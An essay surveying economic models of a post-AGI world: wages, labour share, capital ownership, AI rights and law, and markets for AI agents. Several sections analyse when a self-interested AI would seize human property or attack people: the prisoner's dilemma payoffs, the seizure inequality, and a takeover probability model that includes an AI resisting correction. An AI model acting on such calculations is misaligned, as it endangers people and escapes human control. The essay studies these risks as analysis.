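*Taking AGI Literally*, an April 2026 draft by the economist Tom Cunningham, defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot, and treats it as labour. The calculation starts with 100 million human-equivalent AIs, roughly the number of top-end AI chips (measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents) that may exist in 2030, and doubles them every year. If they all worked in the United States, which has about 170 million workers, the effective labour force would grow by 37% in the first year and 54% in the second, and after a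 few more years it would nearly double annually.

Cunningham writes that doubling the labour force raises GDP by a third. With labour earning two thirds of income, the formula gives 59%, so the error makes the case look weaker than it is. The bigger economy can then build more capital, and output growth approaches doubling each year. Research also speeds up. Only fixed inputs such as land, energy and minerals eventually slow growth.

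Slow adoption limits growth less than one might expect. Suppose that actual output closes only 3.5% of its gap to potential output each year, a half-life of 20 years. After five doublings, potential output is 32 times the starting level, and closing 3.5% of the gap adds more than the entire original economy in a single year. Cunningham's reply to the objection that people are already near the limits of intelligence is that the calculation increases only the quantity of labour. It produces extraordinary growth even if every AI is exactly as able as a person.

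The shakiest step is equating a chip with a person. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, while common estimates for a human brain run from 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, 100 million chips match between 100,000 and 10 million brains. This is only a rough check, because an AI might need more or less computation than a brain for the same work. But if the number of chips doubles every year, a thousandfold error delays the starting point by only about ten years.

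### Restrepo's model of an economy after AGI

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, avoids the choice between labour and capital. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute (computing power) into work. For each kind of work,

X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work done, L is the human contribution, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Where AI cannot yet do the work, α is infinite.

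Restrepo adds two premises. First, α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, including physical and social work. Second, total compute grows without limit. A finite α can still be very large, so AGI makes it possible to automate all work, but not always worthwhile. For example, an excellent AI therapist might use so much compute that human therapists stay cheaper. The first premise rules out patients who would refuse an AI therapist at any price.

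Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If the amount of it stays fixed while the economy grows without limit, its value must also rise without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, food, logistics, science and national security as candidates. Supplementary work can stay fixed without limiting growth, and may include crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics.

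If people alone did some bottleneck work, the output of that work would stay fixed while the output of everything else kept growing. Moving some compute to the bottleneck work would then raise total output. So the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, at least in part, though people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

Once AI can do all the essential work, an hour of human labour is worth the compute that it saves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

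Y = v(Q + H)

Here H is all human work measured in compute, and v is the output from one more unit of compute. Before AGI, compute and human skill multiply each other's value. After AGI, their contributions add up, and doubling Q eventually doubles output. A worker's wage tends to vα, where α is the compute needed to replace that worker. If a worker has several skills, the largest α applies. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than this limit, because otherwise someone would automate those jobs.

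Labour's share of income is then H/(Q + H). If human work is worth 100 units of compute (H) and the economy has 100 units (Q), the share is half. If the economy's compute grows to 9,900 units, the share falls to 1%, although nobody's pay has fallen. The share is even lower with supplementary work, and it always tends to zero as compute grows.

The transition may be disruptive. If a shortage of compute limits automation, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way. If the limit is a lack of better algorithms, a job can go from impossible to automate to cheap to automate almost overnight. Workers with the last skills to be automated earn a scarcity premium until that happens, then lose it suddenly.

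When AI can also do science in Restrepo's model, output grows faster than compute, but not explosively. This result is only partly reassuring, because the model takes the growth of compute as given and so leaves out the possibility that AI also speeds up the design and manufacture of chips.

### Comparative advantage when AIs can be copied

The result that AI takes part in all essential work appears to contradict comparative advantage, the principle that each side should specialise in what it gives up least to make. Restrepo answers that the principle does not require both sides to specialise completely. With two goods and one side much larger than the other, the larger side makes both, and its costs set the prices.

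An AI can make 100 units of good A or 50 units of good B in an hour. A person can make 1 unit of either. To make one B, the AI gives up 2 A and the person gives up only 1 A. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in B, even though the AI makes it fifty times as fast.

Suppose a fixed number of AIs make some of each good, A and B. One B then trades for 2 A, because the AIs give up 2 A to make it. A person working alone would get 1 A from an hour's work, but can now make a B instead and exchange it for 2 A, which is the textbook gain from trade.

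If anyone can start another copy, a customer who wants one more B can rent an AI for a fiftieth of an hour. Nobody will pay a person more than that costs, so

hourly wage ≤ p/50

where p is the price of the compute that runs one AI for an hour. At 1 dollar, the person can earn at most 2 cents an hour. At 1,000 dollars, the limit is 20 dollars. The AI gives up 2 A for each B in both cases, so comparative advantage is exactly the same. It determines what the person should make, and the price of compute determines what the job can pay.

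If wages fall very low, people may also be unable to find work at all. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out that small transaction costs can exceed the value of someone's labour. If explaining the task and checking the result costs 5 cents, nobody will hire a person to do 2 cents' worth of work. A person in a process that otherwise runs at machine speed might even reduce its output. Salib and Goldstein's point that people can still trade with an AI that is better at everything holds even if the AI can be copied, but it does not guarantee that people can earn a living.

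### Why Restrepo finds high wages and others find wages below subsistence

Whether 2 cents an hour is a starvation wage depends on prices. If A and B take only compute to make, then at a compute price of 1 dollar an hour, A costs 1 cent and B costs 2 cents, so an hour's wage buys two units of A or one of B. At a compute price of 1,000 dollars an hour, the wage is 20 dollars but buys the same amount, because the wage and the prices of A and B rise and fall with the price of compute.

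Restrepo proves a general version of this. If a representative slice of the workforce moved to a "no-AGI zone" and carried on as before, it would produce what it used to produce. If competitive markets already put everyone to their best use, the move cannot raise total output, so these workers must be earning at least as much outside the zone. Total wages are therefore at least as high after AGI as before, though particular workers can still lose.

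The proof needs compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If people in the zone also need farmland, they must outbid data centres and solar farms for it, and Restrepo grants that the argument then breaks down. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from that case. With land T included, the production function is

Y = Z L^a K^b T^c, with a + b + c = 1

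If AI multiplies labour by n and capital grows by the same factor, while land and technology stay fixed, wages change by a factor of n^(−c) and land rents by n^(1−c), where c is the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put this share at about 5%. At that share, a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital cuts wages by 29% and raises rents about 700-fold.

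A 29% fall in wages would not be catastrophic, and quite modest technological progress would cancel it. But an hour's wage would rent only a thousandth as much land, and general progress would not change that, because a higher Z raises wages and rents equally. People would need ways of growing food on far less land. Rent is a small part of a grocery bill today, so it could rise a lot before anyone went hungry, but perhaps not 700-fold. The formula also keeps land's share fixed at 5%. Trammell and Patel think the share may stay low for a long time but would presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Wages would then fall much faster.

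Barnett expects technology to support wages for a while and then run into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A nearer danger is that chips may multiply faster than railways, factories and other equipment, leaving too many human and artificial workers for the tools available.

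In the poor farming societies of the past, wages could not stay below subsistence, because the workforce shrank when people starved. But if an AI worker costs less to run than a person costs to feed, the supply of labour can keep growing after human wages fall below the price of food, and wages can stay there. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds are personal judgments and are not calculated from the argument's equations.

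Restrepo and Barnett agree on how competition would set wages. They differ mainly on whether something people need will stay scarce while compute becomes abundant. Barnett's assumption looks better for the long run, since people and computers both need land and energy. It is much less clear whose assumption is better for the first decades after AGI.

### Wages, welfare and who owns the machines

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as their wages collapse, because wages are only one source of income. Restrepo argues similarly that even if land is scarce, wages and rents together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole, but a tenant with no savings owns only their labour.

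Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, give ownership more weight and treat AI as an unusual kind of capital. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so accumulating ordinary capital lowers its return and raises wages. Robots that need no workers stay useful as they multiply, so the share of income that goes to capital tends to 100%. Restrepo reaches the same outcome from the labour side. The long-run outcome depends on whether AI can fully replace people, and modelling AI as capital doesn't rule that out.

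Without wages, income is distributed as unequally as wealth. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country's income is 0.63. It is 0.75 for American wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well above 0.9 for shares in public companies; 42% of Americans own no shares. They conclude that the richest and most patient families will eventually own nearly everything unless governments tax capital heavily, preferably in coordination, since robot factories can easily move to whichever country taxes them least.

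All of this assumes that the owners are people. Trammell and Patel imagine a future in which "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". It would be strange for people to own and inherit something that can found companies and outwit investors. A comment under their essay argues that new forms of capital will appear quickly and that AIs will know far more about them than people do, so the human share of capital will fall to about zero. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains more broadly that key assumptions in such debates often go unstated and are sometimes absurd.

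The comment gives a reason for AIs to end up managing the capital, which is not quite the same as owning it. Pension funds already manage wealth that belongs to people who understand little about investment, and most pensioners still get paid. But courts and regulators protect those pensioners, and it is unclear whether they could protect people whose fund managers are much more capable than the regulator.

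### Kulveit's critique

In February 2026 Kulveit extended this worry into a general criticism of post-AGI economics. An economic model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, so the weak points are the assumptions, many of which are so basic that nobody lists them. Kulveit thinks these assumptions make most economic modelling of the world after AGI irrelevant or misleading.

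One such assumption is that only people consume. If AIs own capital and have goals, their spending is consumption as well. A rise in output could then consist of things that no human wants.

These models also assume that preferences come from outside the economy and are fairly stable. Kulveit compares people living with much more capable AIs to a five-year-old living with adults. Parents can usually change what the child wants, sometimes by manipulation but often by explaining consequences or offering something new. The law protects children for this reason, and economists would not model a group of five-year-olds as independent consumers. If AI could reshape adult preferences as easily, people's choices would no longer be good evidence of what benefits them.

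These models also assume that property rights are secure. Much of what people own exists as an entry in a database, and it stays theirs because a state is able and willing to enforce the entry. Totalitarian and colonial governments have shown how quickly that protection can disappear, even among humans. Assuming secure property therefore means assuming that the law could protect human property from AIs, which is a question for lawyers as much as economists.

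The boundaries of firms may shift too. In Ronald Coase's theory, firms exist because giving orders inside an organisation is sometimes cheaper than buying the same work in a market. AI could make both much cheaper, so nobody knows whether firms would grow, shrink or stop being distinct. Models of competition depend on the number of competitors, which raises the same counting problem as the household assistant and its seventeen copies.

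Kulveit illustrates the combined effect with some arithmetic. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten assumptions, each of which has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten hold is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. This is correct only if the assumptions are independent. If they all stand or fall together, the chance is 60%. If some of them conflict, it can be zero. Several of those above are clearly related: a state that can enforce property rights against AIs can probably also limit how they manipulate people. The calculation further requires that a failure of any single assumption would overturn the conclusion. It is a warning about long lists of unstated conditions, and the figure of 0.6% should not be attached to any particular model.

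Kulveit objects to presenting a narrow model as a forecast of the whole economy, or letting others quote it as one, but does not object to narrow models whose scope is stated.

### Which results survive

A reader of Kulveit's essay asked for an example of a model whose conclusion fails. The reader argued that AIs that consume or that influence what people want do not seem to undercut predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share.

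The reply is right about those two predictions. In Restrepo's model, labour's share falls because compute grows faster than the human workforce, regardless of who spends the proceeds. The conclusions about human welfare are less robust.

| Conclusion | What it needs | If AIs own capital and spend it on their own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows very fast (Cunningham, Restrepo) | AI can do all essential work, and compute keeps growing | Holds, but people may not want the output |
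| Labour's share tends to zero (Restrepo, Trammell and Patel) | Compute far outgrows the human workforce | Holds |
| Total wages exceed those before AGI (Restrepo) | Compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs | Doubtful, since AIs may also want land and energy |
| Most people live better without wages (Barnett and colleagues) | People receive enough income from capital or the state | Fails if people lose both |
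| Today's richest families own the future (Trammell and Patel) | Human heirs keep control of what they own | Fails if control passes to the AIs |

Changeable preferences weaken the last two rows in another way. Relying on voters to demand a tax on capital means assuming that they will keep wanting one, whatever the owners' AIs may tell them. The pessimistic forecasts about wages therefore depend on fewer assumptions about society than the optimistic forecasts about living standards.

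### Byrnes on markets and theft

Byrnes thinks that an economics education can make people worse at thinking about AGI, a harsher but more specific criticism than Kulveit's. He first objects to the words "labour" and "capital". AGI can learn new jobs and start companies like labour, and firms can manufacture it like capital, so intuitions about either will mislead.

Byrnes argues that AGI would have no equilibrium price, based on two ideas that economists already accept. One is that the amount of work to do is not fixed, and the belief that it is fixed is known as the "lump of labour" fallacy. When a population grows, people find new things to do and wages need not fall. The other is that many products get cheaper as firms make more of them. Byrnes applies both ideas to AGI. More AGIs would find more profitable work, which would keep demand high, and making more of them would lower their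 cost, which would lead firms to make still more. Byrnes compares this feedback loop to the one that took humanity from a few thousand individuals to 8 billion.

As stated, this objection is too strong. A market can balance supply and demand at each moment while both grow without limit, as in Restrepo's model. Scarce inputs could also raise costs as production expands, but Byrnes doubts this would last, because brains achieve human-level intelligence using sugar, water and oxygen, with no rare materials. The useful part of the objection is that today's demand for AI workers is a poor guide to how many the economy could absorb.

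Byrnes's third objection is that GDP can fail to reflect large changes. A new technology can transform daily life but barely raise GDP if it is very cheap and regulation keeps other sectors expensive. Slow GDP growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI had stayed ordinary.

The last objection is the most serious. Economics courses show that trade is better than isolation, but they seldom compare it with killing the other party and taking their property. In the example with goods A and B, an AI that trades with a person saves at most a fiftieth of an hour for each hour the person works. The land and energy that keep the person alive might be worth more to the AI than that. The less people can produce relative to AI, the weaker Salib and Goldstein's case that trade can keep the peace. An AI that has no wish to harm anyone, or that faces effective enforcement, would behave differently,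 but neither condition follows from comparative advantage.

### Economists who let machines be agents

Some economists do not share the habit that Byrnes and Kulveit describe, and Kulveit names Anton Korinek as the main exception. In 2018, Korinek proposed describing people and machines with the same equations. In his model, both are "entities" that supply work, absorb resources to maintain or multiply themselves, and grow in number depending on what they absorb. Both also compete for a fixed factor such as land or energy. The ordinary growth model, in which only people consume, is a special case of his.

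The possible outcomes form a frontier of human and machine populations that the economy can sustain. If machines are not very productive, supporting more of them means supporting fewer people, but more productive machines can support a larger human population. Where the economy ends up on this frontier depends on who commands resources. Machines could gain resources inside the property system, by being more productive or more patient savers, or outside it, by trickery or force. Korinek's example of gaining them outside it is a computer virus, which takes computing resources without owning anything or being conscious. An economy that machines run entirely for machines is possible in this framework.

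In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) replaces labour and capital with "hardware", which performs physical action, and "software", which supplies the instructions. Human muscles and robots are both hardware, and human thinking and AI are both software. In this model, people keep their jobs only while they are cheaper than the AI, and labour's share of income drops towards zero.

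With Klaus Prettner, Growiec also models AI takeover. The probability of doom is

p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

where p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p2 that it then takes over, p3 that an AI which takes over has the wrong goals, and p4 that an AI with good goals at the start later resists correction. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so this product, unlike Kulveit's, does not require independence. The numbers are still guesses, but the model does leave room for an outcome in which people do not remain in charge.

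Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey a less dramatic version of the problem, asking how AI agents might deal with people and one another, change markets and organisations, and require new institutions. Korinek's remedies are a guaranteed subsistence income, property that only humans may hold, and policies that steer technology towards human needs. Restricting property to humans would directly address the shortage of land, because AIs could not bid for farmland reserved for people, but it would require a government able to enforce the restriction.

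## Arguments that law and property can govern relations with AI

Reserving farmland for people helps only if AIs obey the law that reserves it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks sharing a law with AIs matters far more than sharing values with them. He made this case in 2009, after asking a class of law and economics students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill.

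Hanson thinks this is the wrong test, and compares it to choosing a new country to live in. A sensible migrant looks for a place that pays well for the migrant's skills, sells good things cheaply and keeps theft and violence in check, not for a nation of short, sickly people or one with the right answers to a survey about values. The same applies to deciding whom to let in. Newcomers' tastes matter a little, because newcomers might crowd the hiking trails or, if they like the same food as residents, make it easier to find. They might also vote to overturn the law, or revolt if they were very unhappy. Otherwise, residents should care about whether newcomers are productive and keep the peace.

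As long as robots are "not vastly more capable than humans" and both sides accept the same law for settling disputes, Hanson would want robots to be as capable as possible. He argues that people need not care much what robots want if robots get it mainly through trade.

### The era of retirement

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects this first era to end eventually, though perhaps only after centuries, with robots doing almost all tasks better than people. People would then be like retirees choosing a country to live in. With few skills to sell, they would depend on the robots' respect for their property. In a vastly richer economy, even a small share of the wealth could pay for a comfortable life.

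The argument for the first era, that people are worth keeping as productive partners, does not carry over to the second, when they are retirees whose savings may be worth stealing. Hanson answers that AIs will need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that people could be safe if AIs use the same law for them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, he recommends playing down the division between "them" and "us", using the same institutions for both, and strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could then save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it might want such contracts too.

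*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how law can protect the weak. The strong gain by stealing from the weak, but the constant fighting makes the group as a whole poorer. Members of a large group can escape this by committing in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict, so that a thief faces the whole group. The commitment holds only while those with most of the power stand by it. Once AIs have most of the power, they decide whether people still count as members.

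Another defender of Hanson's position prefers law because outsiders can check whether it is followed. People choose friends by their values but control companies with rules, because a company told to make cheap red paint may poison a river to do it. Outsiders find it hard to check whether a firm gave its staff proper toilet breaks, and practically impossible to check whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. Most people will be outsiders to any given AI, just as they are to most companies. The same writer accepts that values would matter more if one AI quickly became powerful enough to control everything.

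One of Hanson's readers asked why engineers who can make a robot value obedience to the law would not also give it other good values. This is a fair objection to building obedience into the machine, but Hanson relies more on incentives, which are supposed to work on an AI whatever it wants.

### Conflict without rights

Salib and Goldstein try to work out those incentives with a prisoner's dilemma. It has the following payoffs, where attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently.

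| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the ranking of these numbers matters. An attacker who wins can use everything the loser would have used, but fighting destroys resources, especially if both sides attack. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets only 1,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't change its choice, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

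A right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. Suppose people still make the AI work for them, but the law makes them treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then does better to obey than to fight. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AI from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI also has good reason to expect people to withdraw the right later, because they lose whatever it gives the AI.

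### What contracts change

A contract that courts enforce can make both sides better off. Without courts, a buyer and a seller face a prisoner's dilemma. An honest exchange is worth 3 to each, but a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so they don't trade and get 1 each. If a court can make the cheat pay damages and costs, cheating brings only 2, and honesty becomes the better choice. An AI with the right to contract also needs property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. And it needs the right to sue, or people could force bad bargains on it by threatening to destroy it.

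In the 2025 interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggested to Salib that reputation might partly replace courts. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Present law would also let an AI's owner empty any account the AI had.

A gain of 3 is tiny beside a prize of 5,000, but a war ends the game and trade can continue. After 1,667 rounds, trade has paid 5,001. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. This is too generous to their model. If each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before, trading for ever is worth

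3/(1 − δ)

An endless series of trades is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, so attacking is worth more to the AI however long trade would have lasted. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. With one trade a day, the AI could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3%. In the model, the AI therefore prefers peace only when trade is frequent and large compared with what it could seize.

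Even then, peace is not guaranteed. The new game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to attack if the other attacks. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should cooperate only if it puts the chance of a human attack below one half. If trade is worth 5,100, the chance must be below about 9%. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late. People could exploit an AI that is too weak to fight, so giving up that advantage by granting it rights shows that they intend to cooperate.

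The evidence cited to show that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. These results support the idea that trade can restrain groups with conflicting aims. But these groups had similar abilities, and trade may also have made them like each other more, an effect the model does not assume for AI.

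### The limits Salib and Goldstein acknowledge

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for AIs of "moderate power", which they describe as roughly human level with large margins either way. People can control a weaker AI without a bargain. An AI that could win a war with almost no losses, and had nothing to gain from people, would have no reason to make one, and they accept that humanity would then die whether or not the AI had rights.

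An AI could be better than people at every task and still have only moderate power. It might still lose a lot in a war. It might also gain from trade through comparative advantage, if it were short of advanced chips rather than the energy that people also need.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the rights to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because these rights could suddenly upset the balance of power. They leave open whether AIs should vote. The law would also impose duties on AIs, such as disclosing information to regulators, recording how they use computing power, and not buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain power, because the breach might do no immediate harm. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which could deter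 even an AI they had no hope of defeating.

The rights could also backfire. They might delay a war that people had some chance of winning, giving the AI time to use its earnings to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein think the duties could prevent this, but regulators would have the difficult task of stopping an AI already strong enough to threaten humanity from growing any stronger.

Filan asked Salib what happens if people and AI can both foresee human labour losing its value. People would want to strike before the AI became too strong, and the AI would want to strike before they did. Salib agreed that a predictable future war leads to war now, and recommended being "medium worried". The model works only if both sides believe that trade might continue indefinitely. Filan concluded that it might be better not to find out when human labour will lose its value. Salib still thought that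 knowing more would probably help, because people could use the law to steer towards better outcomes.

Salib offers the United States and Guatemala as an example of peace between unequal parties. No army could stop the United States from seizing Guatemala's natural resources, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. This is a good reason to doubt that the strong always rob the weak. But the two countries differ in power, while their people are equally able as individuals, so the example provides little evidence about parties of unequal ability. An American government that tried to seize the resources would also have to deal with its own voters and with other countries.

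### A law that leaves people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI dispute the step that Hanson's second era depends on. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, they first doubt that there will be a society of AIs. One AI might overtake the others and control everything, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They call this uncertain, and their main argument does not rely on it.

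Even if there are many AIs and they need property rights, two AIs can promise to respect each other's belongings without also agreeing that people, who would be slow and weak by comparison, own most of the Earth. Robbing people need not make an AI look dishonest to other AIs, just as nobody concludes that a farmer is a thief after seeing him collect a hen's eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans never respected the dodo's property, and until fairly recently did not respect the property of people from other cultures.

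Colonized peoples are the most telling example, because they could own things, trade and sign treaties, and colonial powers still took their land while enforcing contracts among their own subjects. The law later covered more people, partly because some of those it already protected argued for the change. Whether AIs would extend their law to people may similarly depend on whether some AIs argue for it.

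Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to have ways of trusting each other that people lack. AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI to represent them both. People could not safely join such an arrangement, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. This is speculative, but if it worked, AIs might need ordinary courts much less than people do, and would gain less from Hanson's shared institutions.

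Yudkowsky and Soares's last argument concerns enforcement. They imagine a city in which mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. By law, mice own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would soon have almost all the real power. We can see that the arrangement is unstable without knowing when the humans would revolt.

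The comparison assumes a great deal, since mice do not know that they own anything and cannot complain when they lose it. A rich person with advanced dementia may be a closer case. Such a person cannot defend an estate but usually keeps it, because relatives and judges protect it, partly out of concern for the owner and partly because they may one day need the same protection. AIs could protect outdated AIs for the second reason and still exclude humans, because they could easily tell the two apart.

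### Carlsmith on fear of the other

Hanson suspects that much of this fear comes from prejudice, and accuses those who worry about AI of "othering" it. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the accusation, these people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and to have goals that would make the future worthless. On this reading, Hanson denies that AIs differ from future humans in either respect, and concludes that the extra fear must be favouritism towards one's own group.

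Carlsmith agrees that people have often mistaken difference for danger, but insists that some differences are dangerous. For example, it is reasonable to fear a neighbour who likes killing. Yudkowsky and others like him do not object to minds made of silicon, and they are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can be happy.

Hanson expects AIs to resemble people because companies will design them for roles that people now fill, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument and raises two independent objections. First, an AI can fit into a job without having the values of the person who used to do it. Second, the incentives that now stop people from killing or overthrowing each other may not restrain AIs that have most of the military and physical power.

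Hanson also argues that future humans will be stranger than we expect, because values change more through competition and chance than through reflection. Carlsmith replies that this is no reason to worry less about AI. If our descendants would otherwise create a world we find worthless, we have a reason to influence their values too. Nearly anyone would be glad of the process that produced their own values, even a future generation devoted to causing suffering. So the fact that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values in advance does not show that we should leave later generations' values alone. Carlsmith still thinks Hanson is right to be uneasy about controlling what later generations want.

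A comment under Carlsmith's essay raises a part of Hanson's accusation that is more relevant to law, which is that those who fear AI tend to assume AIs will form a united front. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. If AIs were divided in the same way, one that tried to rob people might have to fight others. This is a good reply to stories in which all AIs rebel together, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, because people could lose their property without a united front if no AI found them worth defending.

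### When a self-interested AI respects property

A simple inequality helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that an AI cares only about its own goals, and that continued trade with people is worth G to it. If it tries to seize their property, it gives up the trade. With probability q it succeeds and wins a prize S, and otherwise it suffers a penalty L. It does at least as well by respecting property if

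G ≥ qS − (1 − q)L

The following numbers are an illustration and do not estimate anything. Let the prize S be 100 and the penalty L be 50.

| | Gains from trade (G) | Chance of success (q) | Expected value of seizure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with roughly human power | 20 | 0.1 | 10 − 45 = −35 | Respect property |
| Much more powerful AI | 0.1 | 0.99 | 99 − 0.5 = 98.5 | Seize it |

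The first AI would keep the peace even if trade were worth nothing. The second would do so only if the gains from trade were nearly a thousand times as large, or if the penalty rose from 50 to 9,890. The penalty would have to rise that much because harsher punishment does little to deter an AI that almost never fails.

The second AI need not be any cleverer than the first, since greater numbers or speed could also raise q.

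In Hanson's second era, people have little to sell, so G is close to zero. The AI then leaves them alone only if q is no more than L/(S + L), which is one third here. Even an AI far stronger than any person could face odds that poor if other AIs were ready to defend human property. Hanson's hope depends on those other AIs, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why they would help. Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on G, though the duties and the threat to chip production they describe also affect q, S and L. The inequality leaves out the AI's fear that people will attack first, which would make seizure more attractive.

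If the AI also values the law for its own sake, that value V joins the gains from trade:

G + V ≥ qS − (1 − q)L

A V of 98.4 would be just enough to restrain the more powerful AI in the illustration, though a larger prize could still tempt it. An AI that refused to consider illegal seizure would not make this calculation, so its power would not affect whether it seized anything.

The content of the law would still matter. According to *Superintelligence and Law*, AI agents will use contracts and courts, and may to some extent also write, interpret and enforce the law. An AI devoted to whatever law was in force could get the law changed and then take people's property legally. To be safe, it would have to value something more specific, such as people's right to keep what they own. That is a human value, so Hanson's preference for law over values becomes hard to maintain in the second era.

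### Which conditions need a near-human AI

The arguments rely on four different things to keep the peace, and only the first clearly requires AI to stay near human level.

| What protects human property | Near-human ability, speed or number | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish a breach | Needed, because people must identify the culprit, respond in time and win | The AI must plan ahead and want to avoid losses |
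| Trade is worth more than seizure | Not needed for trade itself, but seizure must remain costly | The AI must care about the long run and expect people to keep their bargains |
| Other AIs defend people's property | Not needed | Enough AIs must treat people as owners under their own law |
| The AI values people's legal rights | Not needed | The AI must keep this value even when breaking the law would pay |

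Hanson's first era and most of Salib and Goldstein's proposal depend on the first two rows. Hanson's second era depends on the last two, which require AI to honour the claims of others under a shared law, as people do. They also require AI to behave better than people often have, since people have repeatedly denied the protection of their law to those too weak to insist on it.

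## Protocols and markets for AI agents, and experiments with them

Engineers and economists are already designing rules for AI agents that trade with each other. Most of these designs try to make deals easy to reach and check, and to penalize agents that break them, rather than relying on agents to respect the law for its own sake.

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is the most ambitious plan for using such rules. Its author, Krier, works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity. He starts from Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours could agree on an amount of pollution and a payment that left both better off, without a regulator having to pick the amount. In practice, it is costly for the neighbours to find each other, settle terms and enforce them, so governments impose blunt rules instead. Krier thinks personal AI agents could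 cut these costs so far that people could bargain over almost anything. For example, a family with an asthmatic child might have its agent charge delivery trucks for using the street. A truck's agent would pay or choose another route, and if a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop the price.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter, also predicts that agents will greatly reduce transaction costs. But some of the effort this saves is useful. One of Krier's readers pointed out that AI makes it trivial to send tailored job applications, so an application no longer shows that the applicant wants the job.

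Krier's plan also has trouble with people who hold out for more money. Suppose a developer needs the consent of ten households. Krier would have each one privately enter the lowest payment it would accept, and then pay all of them the same price, to remove the incentive to exaggerate. This works for nine of the households, but the one with the highest price can still gain by exaggerating. If nine would accept 10,000 dollars and the tenth wants 30,000, the common price must be at least 30,000, and the tenth can raise it further by asking for 40,000. The tenth risks the developer refusing the deal, but a more capable agent would be better at guessing how much it could ask for. Krier's remedy is to tax people on the price they name.

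Under Krier's plan, courts would still enforce the agents' contracts, voters would decide who starts with which rights, and the law would forbid anything too dangerous to price, such as making a pathogen. The plan therefore assumes a government that can still control what agents do.

### One booking, step by step

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller bargain, in which two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in a digital currency, which it can spend on requests its own user cares about more. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes many of the mechanisms such a deal would need.

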